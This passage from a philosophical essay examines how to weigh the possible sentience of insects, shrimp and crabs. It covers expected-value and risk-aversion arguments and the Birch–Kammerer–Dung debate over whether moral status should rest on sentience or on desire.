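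- A human lives for 100,000 days, which he rounds up to keep the numbers simple.

The expected value of the farm is then:

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 hedons

The post gives the answer as a thousand hedons, which is ten times too low. Correcting it strengthens Schwitzgebel's point, because the farm is then worth 10,000 human lifetimes in expectation instead of 1,000. The farm would still match the human if the chance of yayfly sentience were only 1 in 10 million. He suggests that if this verdict seems wrong, classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

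The assumption about pleasure matters at least as much as the one about sentience. A human lifetime of 100,000 days is 2.4 million hours, so a millionth of that lifetime's pleasure is what an average person experiences in 2.4 hours. Schwitzgebel therefore assumes that, hour for hour, a yayfly enjoys itself about as much as a human does. That is reasonable for an insect designed for ecstasy, but it would be a bold claim about ordinary gnats. If each fly experienced only a trillionth of a human lifetime's pleasure, the farm would be worth 0.01 hedons, far less than the human.

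*Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* makes a similar criticism of people who argue from large numbers. To show that shrimp or insects should take priority, they need evidence that these animals are probably sentient and also that each can feel enough for their numbers to outweigh any difference in capacity between them and more complex animals. The second kind of evidence may be much harder to get. The post holds people who prioritise more complex animals to the same standard.

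### One gamble, however many insects

An action can have a large expected value and still be very likely to achieve nothing. The yayflies are clones, so either all of them are sentient or none are, and the same is almost certainly true of the processor's crabs. The farm has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing 10 million hedons and a 99.9 per cent chance of producing none. Its expected value of 10,000 hedons is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the farm will never produce that amount. Adding another billion flies would increase the number of hedons the farm might produce, but not the chance that it produces any.

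Supporting several species spreads the risk only if their chances of being sentient are independent. Clatterbuck imagines a donor called Shane, who thinks shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms each have a 0.1 chance of being sentient. He reasons that helping all five gives him a 0.5 chance of helping something sentient. If the five chances were independent, the correct figure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If either all five species are sentient or none are, the figure would still be 0.1.

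The true figure depends on how sentience evolved. Shane's gambles are partly independent if sentience arose separately in several lineages, but nearly the same gamble if it evolved rarely and descendants have kept it. In a comment on *The shrimp bet when big numbers outsprint the evidence*, the philosopher Bob Fischer argues that we should not assume crabs and lobsters have something like pain while shrimp lack it, unless we have strong reasons to believe that a major change occurred. If he is right, different crustaceans tend to be alike in whether they are sentient.

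None of this refutes the expected value principle. Its defenders can reply that a 0.1 per cent chance of an enormous benefit is worth taking even if the chance comes only once. But they cannot reassure a doubtful donor by saying that the results will average out.

### Ignoring very small chances

Philosophers call a decision theory "fanatical" if very unlikely possibilities with very high stakes dominate its recommendations (Baker 2024, *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*). A natural response is to treat chances below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, people could ignore both the mugger's wilder promises and the possibility that a bacterium suffers.

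With numbers this large, a tiny change in credence makes a large difference if it crosses a threshold. If the threshold were 0.001, the yayfly farm would be worth 11,000 hedons to someone with a credence of 0.0011 and nothing to someone with a credence of 0.0009.

People also have good reason to act on very small chances. According to a comment on *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, driving 10 kilometres in Great Britain without a seatbelt adds about a 1 in 73 million chance of a death. A driver who ignored chances below one in a million would never wear a seatbelt. A defender of thresholds could answer that the driver should consider all her journeys together, because over 50,000 such trips the chance is about 1 in 1,500, which is no longer negligible. This is a fair answer, but insects are different because each journey adds an independent chance of a crash, while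 helping more yayflies does not raise the chance that any yayfly is sentient.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold still helps little with real insects. Rethink Priorities' average estimate of the probability that bees are sentient is close to a half, and even a sceptic might put it at 1 in 20. A threshold high enough to exclude insects would also let a demolition contractor ignore a 5 per cent chance that someone was inside a building. Ignoring small chances may therefore be a reasonable answer to Pascal's bugging, but it does little to avoid the rebugnant conclusion.

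Another response to fanaticism is to set a ceiling on how much value any outcome can have, so that each extra million insects adds less than the last. But if there is also a limit on how bad an outcome can be, then torturing another million animals in a world that already contained enormous suffering would make it almost no worse. That is hard to believe, because the next million would suffer just as much as the first.

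### Two kinds of caution

Clatterbuck shows that whether a cautious person would rather help humans or shrimp that may not be sentient depends on what that person is cautious about. In one example, a donor can either raise the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0 each, or raise the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 to 50 each. The shrimp have a 0.1 chance of being sentient, so helping them has a 0.1 chance of doing 1,000,000 units of good and otherwise does none. Helping the people would certainly do 40,000 units of good. Under the expected value principle, the donor should help the shrimp, because 0.1 × 1,000,000 is 100,000.

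A donor might be averse to the worst outcome, in which an enormous number of shrimp are suffering and nobody has helped them. To model this, Clatterbuck uses a method from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which shrinks the probability of anything better than that outcome, for example by squaring it. The 0.9 chance that the shrimp feel nothing becomes 0.81, so the chance that they are suffering effectively rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

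A donor might instead be averse to making no difference. She discounts the probability that her gift changes anything, so a 0.1 chance of helping a sentient shrimp counts as 0.01.

| Donor's attitude | Value of helping the shrimp | Value of helping the people |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to the worst outcome | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to making no difference | 10,000 | 40,000 |

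Only a donor with the last attitude should help the people. Even she should help the shrimp if she thinks their chance of sentience is above 0.2, and Rethink Priorities' average estimate is about twice that. Clatterbuck adds an option that would raise the welfare of a million chickens from −1 to 1 each, with a 0.9 chance that chickens are sentient. A donor averse to making no difference should value this at 0.81 × 2,000,000, or 1,620,000 units. Clatterbuck's table gives half that figure, but both are far above the 40,000 for the people. Aversion to futility may therefore lead donors to put humans ahead of insects, but not ahead of chickens.

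Philosophers also disagree about whether this aversion is reasonable. According to Clatterbuck, Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that a donor who insists on making a difference cares more about her own role than about how the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that someone could care, for the world's sake, about how many possible futures an action improves as well as how much it improves them on average. If a donor moves millions from malnourished children to farmed insects, and insects have a 1 per cent chance of being sentient, the money achieves nothing in 99 futures out of 100.

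Squaring the probability of the better result can also mean that two crab processors with the same beliefs and values should treat their crabs differently, only because they started from different practices. Suppose a processor's credence that crabs are sentient is 0.4 and it currently boils them without stunning. Starting to stun would bring a net gain of 40,000 units if crabs are sentient and a loss of 10,000 if they are not. With the 0.4 chance of the better result squared, the change is worth −10,000 + (0.16 × 50,000), or −2,000, so the processor should go on boiling them alive. Now suppose it already stuns them. Stopping would lose 40,000 units if crabs are sentient and gain 10,000 if they are not. With the 0.6 chance of the better result squared, the change is worth −40,000 + (0.36 × 50,000), or −22,000, so the processor should go on stunning them.

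The effect of aversion to the worst outcome does not depend on whether the processor already stuns. It would lower the processor's break-even credence from 0.2 to about 0.11. Aversion to making no difference would raise it to about 0.45 for a processor that does not yet stun.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a principle is distinctively precautionary only if it sometimes requires us to give up more than the expected loss to avoid a bad outcome. An example would be giving up 10 units to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is only 5. They are not sure whether Birch's principle is precautionary in this sense. In a commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki (2026) asks him to distinguish more clearly between competing kinds of risk aversion, because they lead to different policies. A citizens' panel told only to "err on the side of caution" could reasonably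 choose any of these policies.

Different attitudes to risk also lead to different priorities among wild animals. People averse to the worst outcome would favour the most abundant species, while people averse to making no difference would favour those more likely to be sentient. Rethink Priorities' *Risk aversion in wild animal welfare* still concludes that inaction is hard to justify on any of these attitudes, because no other area of animal welfare is larger.

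Holden Karnofsky, whom Clatterbuck quotes, defends the preference for known risks over uncertain ones. He objects that a simple ranking by expected value treats a rough guess the same as a well-grounded estimate. A guess that allows for enormous benefits can then outrank careful evidence of moderate ones, which rewards ignorance. One remedy is to adjust rough estimates towards the results of similar projects, but this works badly for shrimp because nobody knows what earlier shrimp projects achieved. Clatterbuck and Fischer have since developed the argument in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024). *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* cites them for the view that aversion to risk or ambiguity may decisively undermine the argument from numbers.

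### Limits on adding up

Some philosophers deny that many small harms can add up to outweigh a large one. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post compares the yayfly case to a familiar worry about utilitarianism, that enough mild headaches could outweigh an hour of torture. If no number of headaches is worse than the torture, perhaps no number of faint insect pleasures is better than a good human life.

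The limit is hard to reconcile with comparisons between similar harms. An hour of torture for one person is surely less bad than slightly milder torture for a thousand people, and that is less bad than still milder torture for a million. Someone who accepts every such comparison eventually has to conclude that enough headaches are worse than the torture. To avoid this, she has to hold that at some step a tiny reduction in severity outweighs any increase in numbers. The limit also covers only minor harms, so whether it applies to insects depends on how much a crushed or boiled insect feels. If chickens' capacity for welfare is about a third of a human's, as Rethink Priorities estimates, the limit does little to weaken their claims.

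*A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, by Knutsson and Munthe, bases our duty towards animals of uncertain sentience on character rather than on totals. They argue that a morally decent person pays attention to how crustaceans, snails and insects fare and is cautious about harming them. She can do this without working out how many ants equal one human, so the duty cannot take over her life just because there are so many ants. But the view gives her less guidance on whether to donate to help shrimp or people.

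Numbers are hard to exclude completely. Another commenter on Schwitzgebel's post argues that even people who reject utilitarianism reach the rebugnant conclusion if they believe that promoting well-being is one of life's central tasks. Clatterbuck notes that basing value on rationality does not completely avoid the problem either. If there is a small probability that bees are rational to some degree, and we weigh that possibility by its expected value, the number of bees becomes important again.

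### What Sebo accepts, and what he hopes to avoid

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both the rebugnant conclusion and Pascal's bugging in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible. He also thinks we should expect to find these two implausible even if they are correct, because people favour themselves, their own species and the way things are, and have little feel for very large numbers.

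This is a good reason not to treat a feeling of absurdity as decisive. But the same doubts apply to the intuitions that make utilitarianism attractive. If we can't trust our sense of scale when we resist the conclusion about ants, it is unclear why we should trust it when we judge that two million happy people are better than one million. Sebo's argument lowers our confidence in the objection but gives us no new reason to believe utilitarianism.

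He expects utilitarians to avoid some of the practical consequences, at least for now, and gives three reasons. We know much more about how to give good lives to humans and other large animals than to insects, most of whose young die early. What happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the far future and how well they live, so looking after people now may be the best way to help other creatures later. And we don't know whether insects' lives are good or bad on balance.

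These reasons may not last. If people learn how to improve insects' lives, the first will no longer apply. The argument about indirect effects protects humans mainly because they are useful to other beings, and Sebo admits that it replaces one surprising conclusion with another. Our lack of knowledge is also a reason only if it is nearly total. If we have even a little idea of what is good for nematodes, their numbers could make up for how little we know.

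Sebo nevertheless thinks utilitarians should already give small animals much more weight than they do. If a policy on farming, deforestation or building creates or removes large numbers of insects, he thinks that should count for or against the policy, depending on how good the insects' lives are. This recommendation is much milder than the principle behind it.

### Whether the moderate advice fits the principles

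Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that Birch and Sebo both bring their readers close to a radical demotion of human interests and then back away from it. They claim only that if certain ethical principles are correct, then given what scientists are learning about animals, humanity deserves far less priority than it gets. They do not claim that humans should come last.

They illustrate the problem for Sebo with a runaway trolley that will kill either one human stranger or two ants. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo takes seriously the possibilities that ants matter, that every being that matters has an equal stake in life, and that we can add up lives. Together, these views seem to require saving the ants. Weighting by probability makes the result less extreme, since at a credence of 0.1 two ants would count for only a fifth of a life. But eleven ants would then outweigh the stranger, which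 most people will find almost as hard to accept.

The reviewers also object to Sebo's chapter title "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", because nobody should assume a harm will happen when its chance is one in a trillion. They think that if his principles are right, his advice that humans should prioritise themselves somewhat less is too mild. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they argue, the world is full of atrocities, and Sebo's advice is like urging a murderous slave owner to be slightly less brutal.

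Birch leaves citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate, and the reviewers think these panels are what protects human interests. A panel would never vote to demolish London to prevent insect deaths there, but the reviewers ask what in Birch's principles rules it out. If each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and how much it could feel, insects might have about a hundred representatives for every human one. The reviewers imagine a philosopher, "Birch+", who accepts Birch's principles, concludes that human panels will inevitably violate them, and recommends something far more radical.

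The charge fits Sebo better than Birch. Birch's principle forbids causing gratuitous suffering, and a person can accept it without thinking that we should add up everyone's interests and serve the largest total. Demolishing London might not even reduce insect deaths, since the countryside that replaced it would probably contain more insects. But if "proportionate" allows people to kill millions of insects for a road, Birch needs to explain why the road is worth it. He could say that human lives are richer, or that people may give some priority to their own kind. The reviewers suspect that the first answer is self-serving, because it places the decisive threshold just below humans and allows no higher one that would give some future being priority over us.

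Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about how to respond to their own argument. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

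## Whether moral status should rest on sentience at all

Weighing insects against people by the probability that insects are sentient makes sense only if there is a fact about whether they are, and if that fact matters morally. Tye, Birch and Sebo reason about crabs on this basis. Dawkins leaves open whether crabs are sentient, but still assumes the question has an answer. Some philosophers who believe that the mind is entirely physical doubt one or both assumptions. If they are right, part of our uncertainty about animals is not ignorance of a fact, and no experiment will remove that part.

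### One word, two properties

Materialists hold that minds consist entirely of physical processes. Many, known as type-B materialists, accept that nobody could work this out just by thinking about experience. We can easily imagine a "zombie", a physical copy of a person that has no experiences, even if no such creature is possible. In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) argues that type-B materialism has a troubling consequence for ethics, because it leaves unclear what the word "consciousness" refers to.

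People's beliefs about a thing usually help to determine what their word for it refers to. For example, someone who believes that "platypuses" are egg-laying mammals is evidently thinking of platypuses. But people tend to believe that their experiences are physically inexplicable and unknowable from the outside, and type-B materialists think that many such beliefs are false. Patients with muddled ideas about arthritis can rely on doctors to know what "arthritis" means. Experts can't help in this way with "consciousness", because textbooks explain the word by directing readers to their own experiences.

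A type-B materialist therefore has to say that "consciousness" refers to whatever physical property our use of the word tracks. This property must be present when we consciously see a blue sky and absent when we digest breakfast. The philosopher David Papineau pointed out that more than one property fits. If global workspace theory is true, every conscious state in a human has both a functional property (the brain is broadcasting its content widely) and a neural property (the activity of the particular cortical cells that do the broadcasting). In humans the two always occur together, so our use of the word doesn't favour one over the other.

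In other animals they may come apart. A bird, a fish or an octopus might broadcast information without a cortex. If "consciousness" refers to the functional property, that animal is conscious, and if it refers to the neural one, it is not. Birch draws the ethical conclusion like this:

1. If a being's interests register in its experience, for example through pain or pleasure, they deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but has no experiences.
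2. For many animals other than mammals, whether their interests register in experience depends on whether the states that drive them towards or away from things are conscious.
3. The word "consciousness" refers indeterminately to a neural property that these animals lack and a functional property that many of them have.
4. So for many of these animals, there is no fact about whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

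The indeterminacy in Birch's argument could affect every bird, fish, insect and octopus. This differs from ordinary vagueness, such as the lack of an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Some ancestors of mammals may likewise have had brains that were borderline cases of having a cortex, but Birch regards that kind of indeterminacy as mild because few living species are likely to be on the border.

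Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, suggests a way to break the tie. Someone might use "that sort of neighbourhood" for certain places that are all both prosperous and low in gun ownership. If she correctly predicts that litter there will soon disappear, and prosperity explains why, she is probably talking about prosperity. We make similar predictions about consciousness, such as that people will later remember what they consciously saw. Birch replies that the functional and neural properties explain these successes equally well, because the neural activity is how a human brain does the broadcasting. Only predictions about creatures that lack the neural property could favour one property over the other, and we can't assume that those predictions succeed without assuming that such creatures can be conscious.

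The argument doesn't affect people who think that consciousness is something beyond physical processes, since on their view the word refers to that further thing. Its scope also depends on where in the brain consciousness arises. If Merker is right that it arises in the midbrain, fish and birds may well share the relevant neural property with us, and the problem would mainly concern invertebrates.

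### Acting when there is no fact

People still have to decide how to treat animals whose consciousness is indeterminate. Birch considers four rules and finds a serious difficulty with each.

| Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Treat these animals either as conscious or as unconscious, but be consistent | One arbitrary choice determines how someone treats most animals |
| Treat them as conscious whenever they might suffer, exactly like animals that definitely are | It gives no priority to a definitely conscious animal if we can save only one animal from torture |
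| Treat them as conscious, but always put definitely conscious animals first | It favours animals for having brains like ours |
| Treat them as conscious, but give definitely conscious animals extra weight | It also favours brains like ours, and any figure for the extra weight seems arbitrary |

He argues against favouring brains like ours by imagining a species of bird that evolves human-level intelligence and its own ethics. It would be indeterminate whether the birds' word for consciousness referred to the functional property or to the neural mechanism in bird brains. Under the first rule, the birds could decide that humans are unconscious, and under the last two they could rank human suffering below their own. If we think they would be making a mistake, we should hesitate to do the same to them.

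The example supports the second rule more than Birch allows. If it seems unfair for birds to discount us because we lack their kind of neuron, then perhaps we care about the functional property, whatever the word "consciousness" refers to. A materialist could accept this and treat the neural property as irrelevant to ethics. She would then have to argue that the functional property matters, because she could no longer simply say that a creature with it has experiences.

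The four responses to uncertainty would also need reinterpreting. Suppose the seafood processor has a credence of 0.6 that crabs have the functional property and is sure that they lack the neural one. Suppose also that any crab with the functional property would have states that drive it away from boiling water. The 0.6 is an ordinary probability, and experiments could change it. But there is no further probability that a crab with the functional property is conscious, because there is no fact about whether it is. The processor instead has to choose a weight for such a crab's interests, where 1 means that they count as much as those of a definitely sentient animal. Stunning is then worth 0.6 × 5 units multiplied by that weight, which exceeds its cost of 1 unit per crab if the weight is above one-third. Sebo's formula would still work, but one of the numbers in it would be a moral choice.

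If there is no fact about whether crabs feel pain, precautions would lose part of their usual justification, which is that we might be making a terrible mistake about that fact. Someone could know everything about a crab's nervous system and still have to decide how to treat it. Tye's use of Newton's rule would support the claim that crabs share a functional cause of behaviour with us, but not that they feel pain. Dawkins's tests would be unaffected, though she could no longer expect science to settle the question of consciousness, which she sets aside.

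### Whether introspection can vouch for the badness of pain

In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), François Kammerer concludes that ethics should stop relying on consciousness. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for any experience, so his conclusion also applies to sentientism in the narrow sense used here. He objects to the idea that experiences have a special importance that even the most similar unconscious states lack. For example, we would worry greatly about pain felt during surgery, but hardly at all about similar brain activity in an anaesthetised patient who feels nothing.

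Kammerer compares sentience in modern ethics to the will of God. Believers agreed that they had to obey God's will but disagreed about what it was and who could know it. Many philosophers now agree that sentience determines who has a special moral status but disagree about what sentience is and which creatures have it.

His first argument is a version of the argument from indeterminacy. He expects other animals to have processes that resemble human consciousness in some respects and at some levels of description, but not in others. In some cases, whether the resemblance is close enough to count as consciousness would then be a decision about how to use the word "conscious". He thinks moral status cannot depend on such a decision, though he admits that people who don't believe in objective moral facts might accept that it does.

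His second argument concerns justification, and it would apply even if there were always a fact about which creatures are conscious:

1. The main reason for thinking that experience has special value is that it seems obvious when we attend to our own pain. We don't need a moral theory to know that the pain is bad.
2. If materialism is true, introspection misleads us about experience, because it presents experience as something non-physical that we know directly.
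3. So we should not put special trust in what introspection suggests about the value of experience.
4. So our belief that experience has special value loses its main support.

This argument does not show that pain isn't bad, but Kammerer thinks it makes our conviction that pain is bad no more reliable than our other moral impressions, which can be badly wrong. Most ancient Greeks, for example, seem to have thought that slavery was not bad in itself. If scientists found that consciousness is the broadcasting of information in the brain, Kammerer would ask why broadcasting should have any special value.

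He also considers strong illusionism, the view that consciousness, as philosophers usually define it, does not exist but only seems to. He argues that if it doesn't exist, it can't be what gives anyone moral status. The philosopher Galen Strawson has complained that on such a view nobody has ever suffered. The illusionist Keith Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that illusionists reject only a mistaken account of what suffering is. He compares them to biologists who denied that life was a "vital force" without denying that people were alive. He holds that pain is real, and that it is a complex reaction of body and mind to harm. He thinks this view should make ethical decisions easier and widen our moral concern. The preprint *Defending Sentientism* similarly holds that illusionism threatens only a narrow version of sentientism, which requires experiences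 to have the special properties that illusionists reject.

This answers the charge that illusionists must deny suffering. But Kammerer can still ask whether the real process that people mistake for consciousness, whatever it is, is determinately present in a crab, and why we should trust our impression that it matters. His case against basing moral status on sentience therefore depends mostly on these two arguments.

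### Dung's defence and Kammerer's answer

Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) replies to both arguments. Dung points out that widespread indeterminacy follows from type-B materialism, not from materialism in general. Type-A materialists think our concept of consciousness is already partly about what physical systems do. For example, most people would agree that someone who reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, and that a machine that looks up every response in a giant table is not conscious. Dung suggests that many such beliefs together could single out one property as what we mean by "consciousness". He thinks sentientism is better supported than type-B materialism, so anyone who has to give one up should give up type-B materialism.

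Borderline cases would remain, but Dung argues that these are normal in ethics. Perhaps someone ought to give $10 a month to charity and has no duty to give a million, but there is no exact cent at which the duty stops. He adds that if materialism is true, any plausible basis for moral status, including rationality and preferences, will have borderline cases too.

In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), Kammerer answers that believing a word has one referent doesn't guarantee that it does. If he regularly met identical twins who both called themselves Bob, and he took them for one man, nothing in his idea of Bob would make the name refer to one twin instead of the other. Our other beliefs about consciousness don't settle whether the word refers to a neural or a functional property, because they conflict. Many people doubt that a whole nation could become conscious by passing messages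 in the pattern of a working brain, which suggests that the word refers to the neural property. Many also think that someone would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced each neuron with a silicon part that did the same job, which suggests that it refers to the functional one.

This is a strong objection to the hope that ordinary beliefs will settle what the word refers to. But it assumes that no later theory could give us good reason to revise one of the conflicting beliefs, as people have done with many other beliefs.

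Dung holds that introspection is reliable when we judge that we are in pain or seeing a red tomato, but misleading when these states seem non-physical. He counts the judgement "whatever this is, it is bad" as reliable because it leaves open whether pain is physical.

Kammerer gives three reasons for doubting this. First, we were certain, not just fairly confident, that pain has special value, and certainty is easily shaken. A single mistake in the Bible is a bigger problem for someone who thinks it infallible than for someone who already thinks it contains errors. Second, part of our certainty comes from the impression that we know our pains directly, which he thinks is false. Third, the judgement that pain has a value that similar unconscious states lack attributes something extraordinary to experience, as the misleading judgements do.

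Kammerer also says that Dung defends a weaker claim than the one Kammerer attacked. Dung argues that consciousness sometimes matters morally, while Kammerer denies that it matters in a way that its nearest unconscious counterparts do not. The distinction is fair, though much of Dung's case does compare conscious and unconscious states, since he argues that conscious pain is far worse than unconscious pain processing.

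Kammerer's argument about introspection gives us reason to be less than certain that felt pain is especially bad, but it is harder to see why it should leave us with much doubt. Dung also supports sentientism by comparing cases, such as surgery with and without anaesthetic, and on the grounds that it can explain other moral beliefs. Both kinds of support depend partly on introspection, because they rely partly on what we think pain is like. But few moral beliefs have more support than the belief that agony is bad, and someone deciding whether to stun crabs doesn't need to be certain of it. Kammerer concedes that it is difficult to say exactly how much justification for the belief we lose.

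### Desires instead of feelings

An ethics that isn't based on sentience needs another account of why it is wrong to hurt an animal. The one Kammerer describes in most detail is based on desire. An animal in pain usually wants the pain to stop, and on this view hurting it is bad because that desire goes unsatisfied. He also mentions a Kantian ethics based on reason as another option.

He takes much of this from Carruthers, who developed the idea while defending a far more extreme view of animals. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers assumed that no animals, except perhaps the great apes, have conscious mental states, and asked whether sympathy for them would then be a mistake. Carruthers had earlier tentatively argued that it would, but now argued that it would not, because the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of desire, which does not require feeling.

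Carruthers supports this with two cases. A pure masochist would welcome certain pains for their own sake, and it is hard to see how those pains harm him. People who have taken some types of morphine report that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them. Carruthers concludes that the sensation of pain is bad only because people normally want not to have it. He adds that a frustrated desire harms a creature only if the creature believes it has not got what it wanted.

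These cases show that a bare sensation need not be bad, which sentientists can accept. They hold that pain matters because it feels unpleasant, and the morphine may have removed the unpleasantness while leaving the rest of the sensation. The cases do not establish whether the harm in ordinary pain lies in the unpleasant feeling or in the frustrated desire, since the two nearly always occur together.

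In his later work, Carruthers thinks that people who care about animals can carry on as before even if consciousness has no special moral role. Kammerer disagrees. He argues that if we cared about animal pain partly because we know from our own case how bad pain is, we need a new reason, though he leaves open what it will be. Frustration may seem obviously bad to us only because we imagine how it feels, so a desire-based ethics needs a new reason too. Few people would pity the imagined mechanical bird, for example, though its aim goes unmet.

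Kammerer also agrees with Dawkins that researchers can study what animals want without deciding whether they are conscious. But Dawkins sets consciousness aside only until science makes more progress, while Kammerer thinks ethics should drop it for good. Dawkins's health-and-wants definition leaves open which creatures matter, and Kammerer uses desires to decide this. The philosopher Neil Levy similarly suggests that mental states which may not be conscious can account for much of a creature's moral standing. He thinks we have less reason to doubt that insects and other arthropods have such states than that they are conscious.

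### What a worm wants

Kammerer argues that desires avoid indeterminacy because we can define them by what they do, without relying on introspection. There would then be a fact about which creatures have desires, even if we didn't know it. But the answer depends on which definition we choose. The worm *C. elegans*, which makes very simple trade-offs, has desires if a desire is any internal state that moves a creature towards what it needs. If a desire requires the creature to represent what it is after, the worm probably has none, though a bee that remembers which colour means strong sugar may have some.

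Researchers could know everything about a worm's nervous system and still disagree about whether it wants food, because the question is partly about how to use the word "want". The same problem led Kammerer to reject consciousness as a basis for moral status. He responds by treating desire as a matter of degree. His scale ranges from basic forms of valuing, which some scientists attribute even to bacteria, to human caring, in which people want something to flourish and also want to go on wanting it. He thinks more sophisticated desires matter more, and that the scale should change as we learn more about minds.

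If desire is a matter of degree, nobody has to say exactly where it begins. But someone still has to decide how much each degree counts morally, and no experiment can measure that. Treating desire this way also makes the numbers problem worse, because if a bacterium's faint preference for sugar has any weight and we add up such preferences, bacteria could outweigh all animals. Kammerer could refuse to add them up, as critics of utilitarianism do.

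Another worry is that some desires may not matter morally. In experiments by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to notice. This suggests that the brain can assign value unconsciously. Reinforcement learning algorithms, computer programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, also represent value. Birch thinks that if such representations were always unconscious, they would not give a being's interests the higher priority, because we would still want to ask whether the being feels any of this. Brian Tomasik argues that these algorithms may matter morally because they may be conscious.

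For crabs, the desire view has a practical advantage. Crabs will probably work to avoid harmful heat, so the processor would not need to estimate how likely they are to be conscious. It would instead have to judge how strong and sophisticated their desire to avoid the heat is, and stun them if frustrating that desire counts for more than 1 unit per crab. Someone who thinks that unfelt desires count for almost nothing will still want to know whether crabs feel anything.

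### Experience without pleasure or pain

A creature might also be conscious without being sentient, like the indifferent robot that DeGrazia imagines. He holds that consciousness alone gives a being neither interests nor moral status, so people could use such robots without exploiting them. If engineers gave the robots feelings to make them work better, the engineers would have to stop treating them as mere tools.

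The philosopher David Chalmers offers a contrary example, the Vulcan, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans think, perceive, remember and imagine, but never feel good or bad. Birch finds it intuitively wrong to destroy such a being for no reason, or to give its interests lower priority than a human's just because it lacks pleasure and pain. But he also considers an animal, described by the philosopher Andrew Lee, whose only experience is of slight brightness. It is hard to believe that this experience gives the animal's interests any extra priority.

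Birch reconciles the two cases by asking whether a being experiences its interests being met or frustrated. The Vulcan does, because it has goals that it endorses on reflection and is aware of succeeding or failing at them, but the animal that sees only brightness does not. Creatures that cannot reflect on their goals experience their interests being met or frustrated through pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which is why these feelings matter so much for most animals.

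DeGrazia could reply that if a Vulcan really cared about its goals, it would feel some satisfaction when it reached them, and so would be sentient. DeGrazia's own robot cares about nothing, so it isn't a Vulcan in Birch's sense. The dispute is about whether a being can care without feeling. Kammerer has less reason to worry about this question, since on a desire-based view the Vulcan matters because it wants things.

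The disagreement about Vulcans probably makes little difference to the moral status of bees and crabs, because there is no good evidence that they reflect on their goals. If a crab could see light and dark but nothing ever felt good or bad to it, neither DeGrazia nor Birch would give its interests extra priority because of what it sees. On the desire-based view, the crab's moral status would depend on whether it had desires, such as wanting to get out of a cooking pot.
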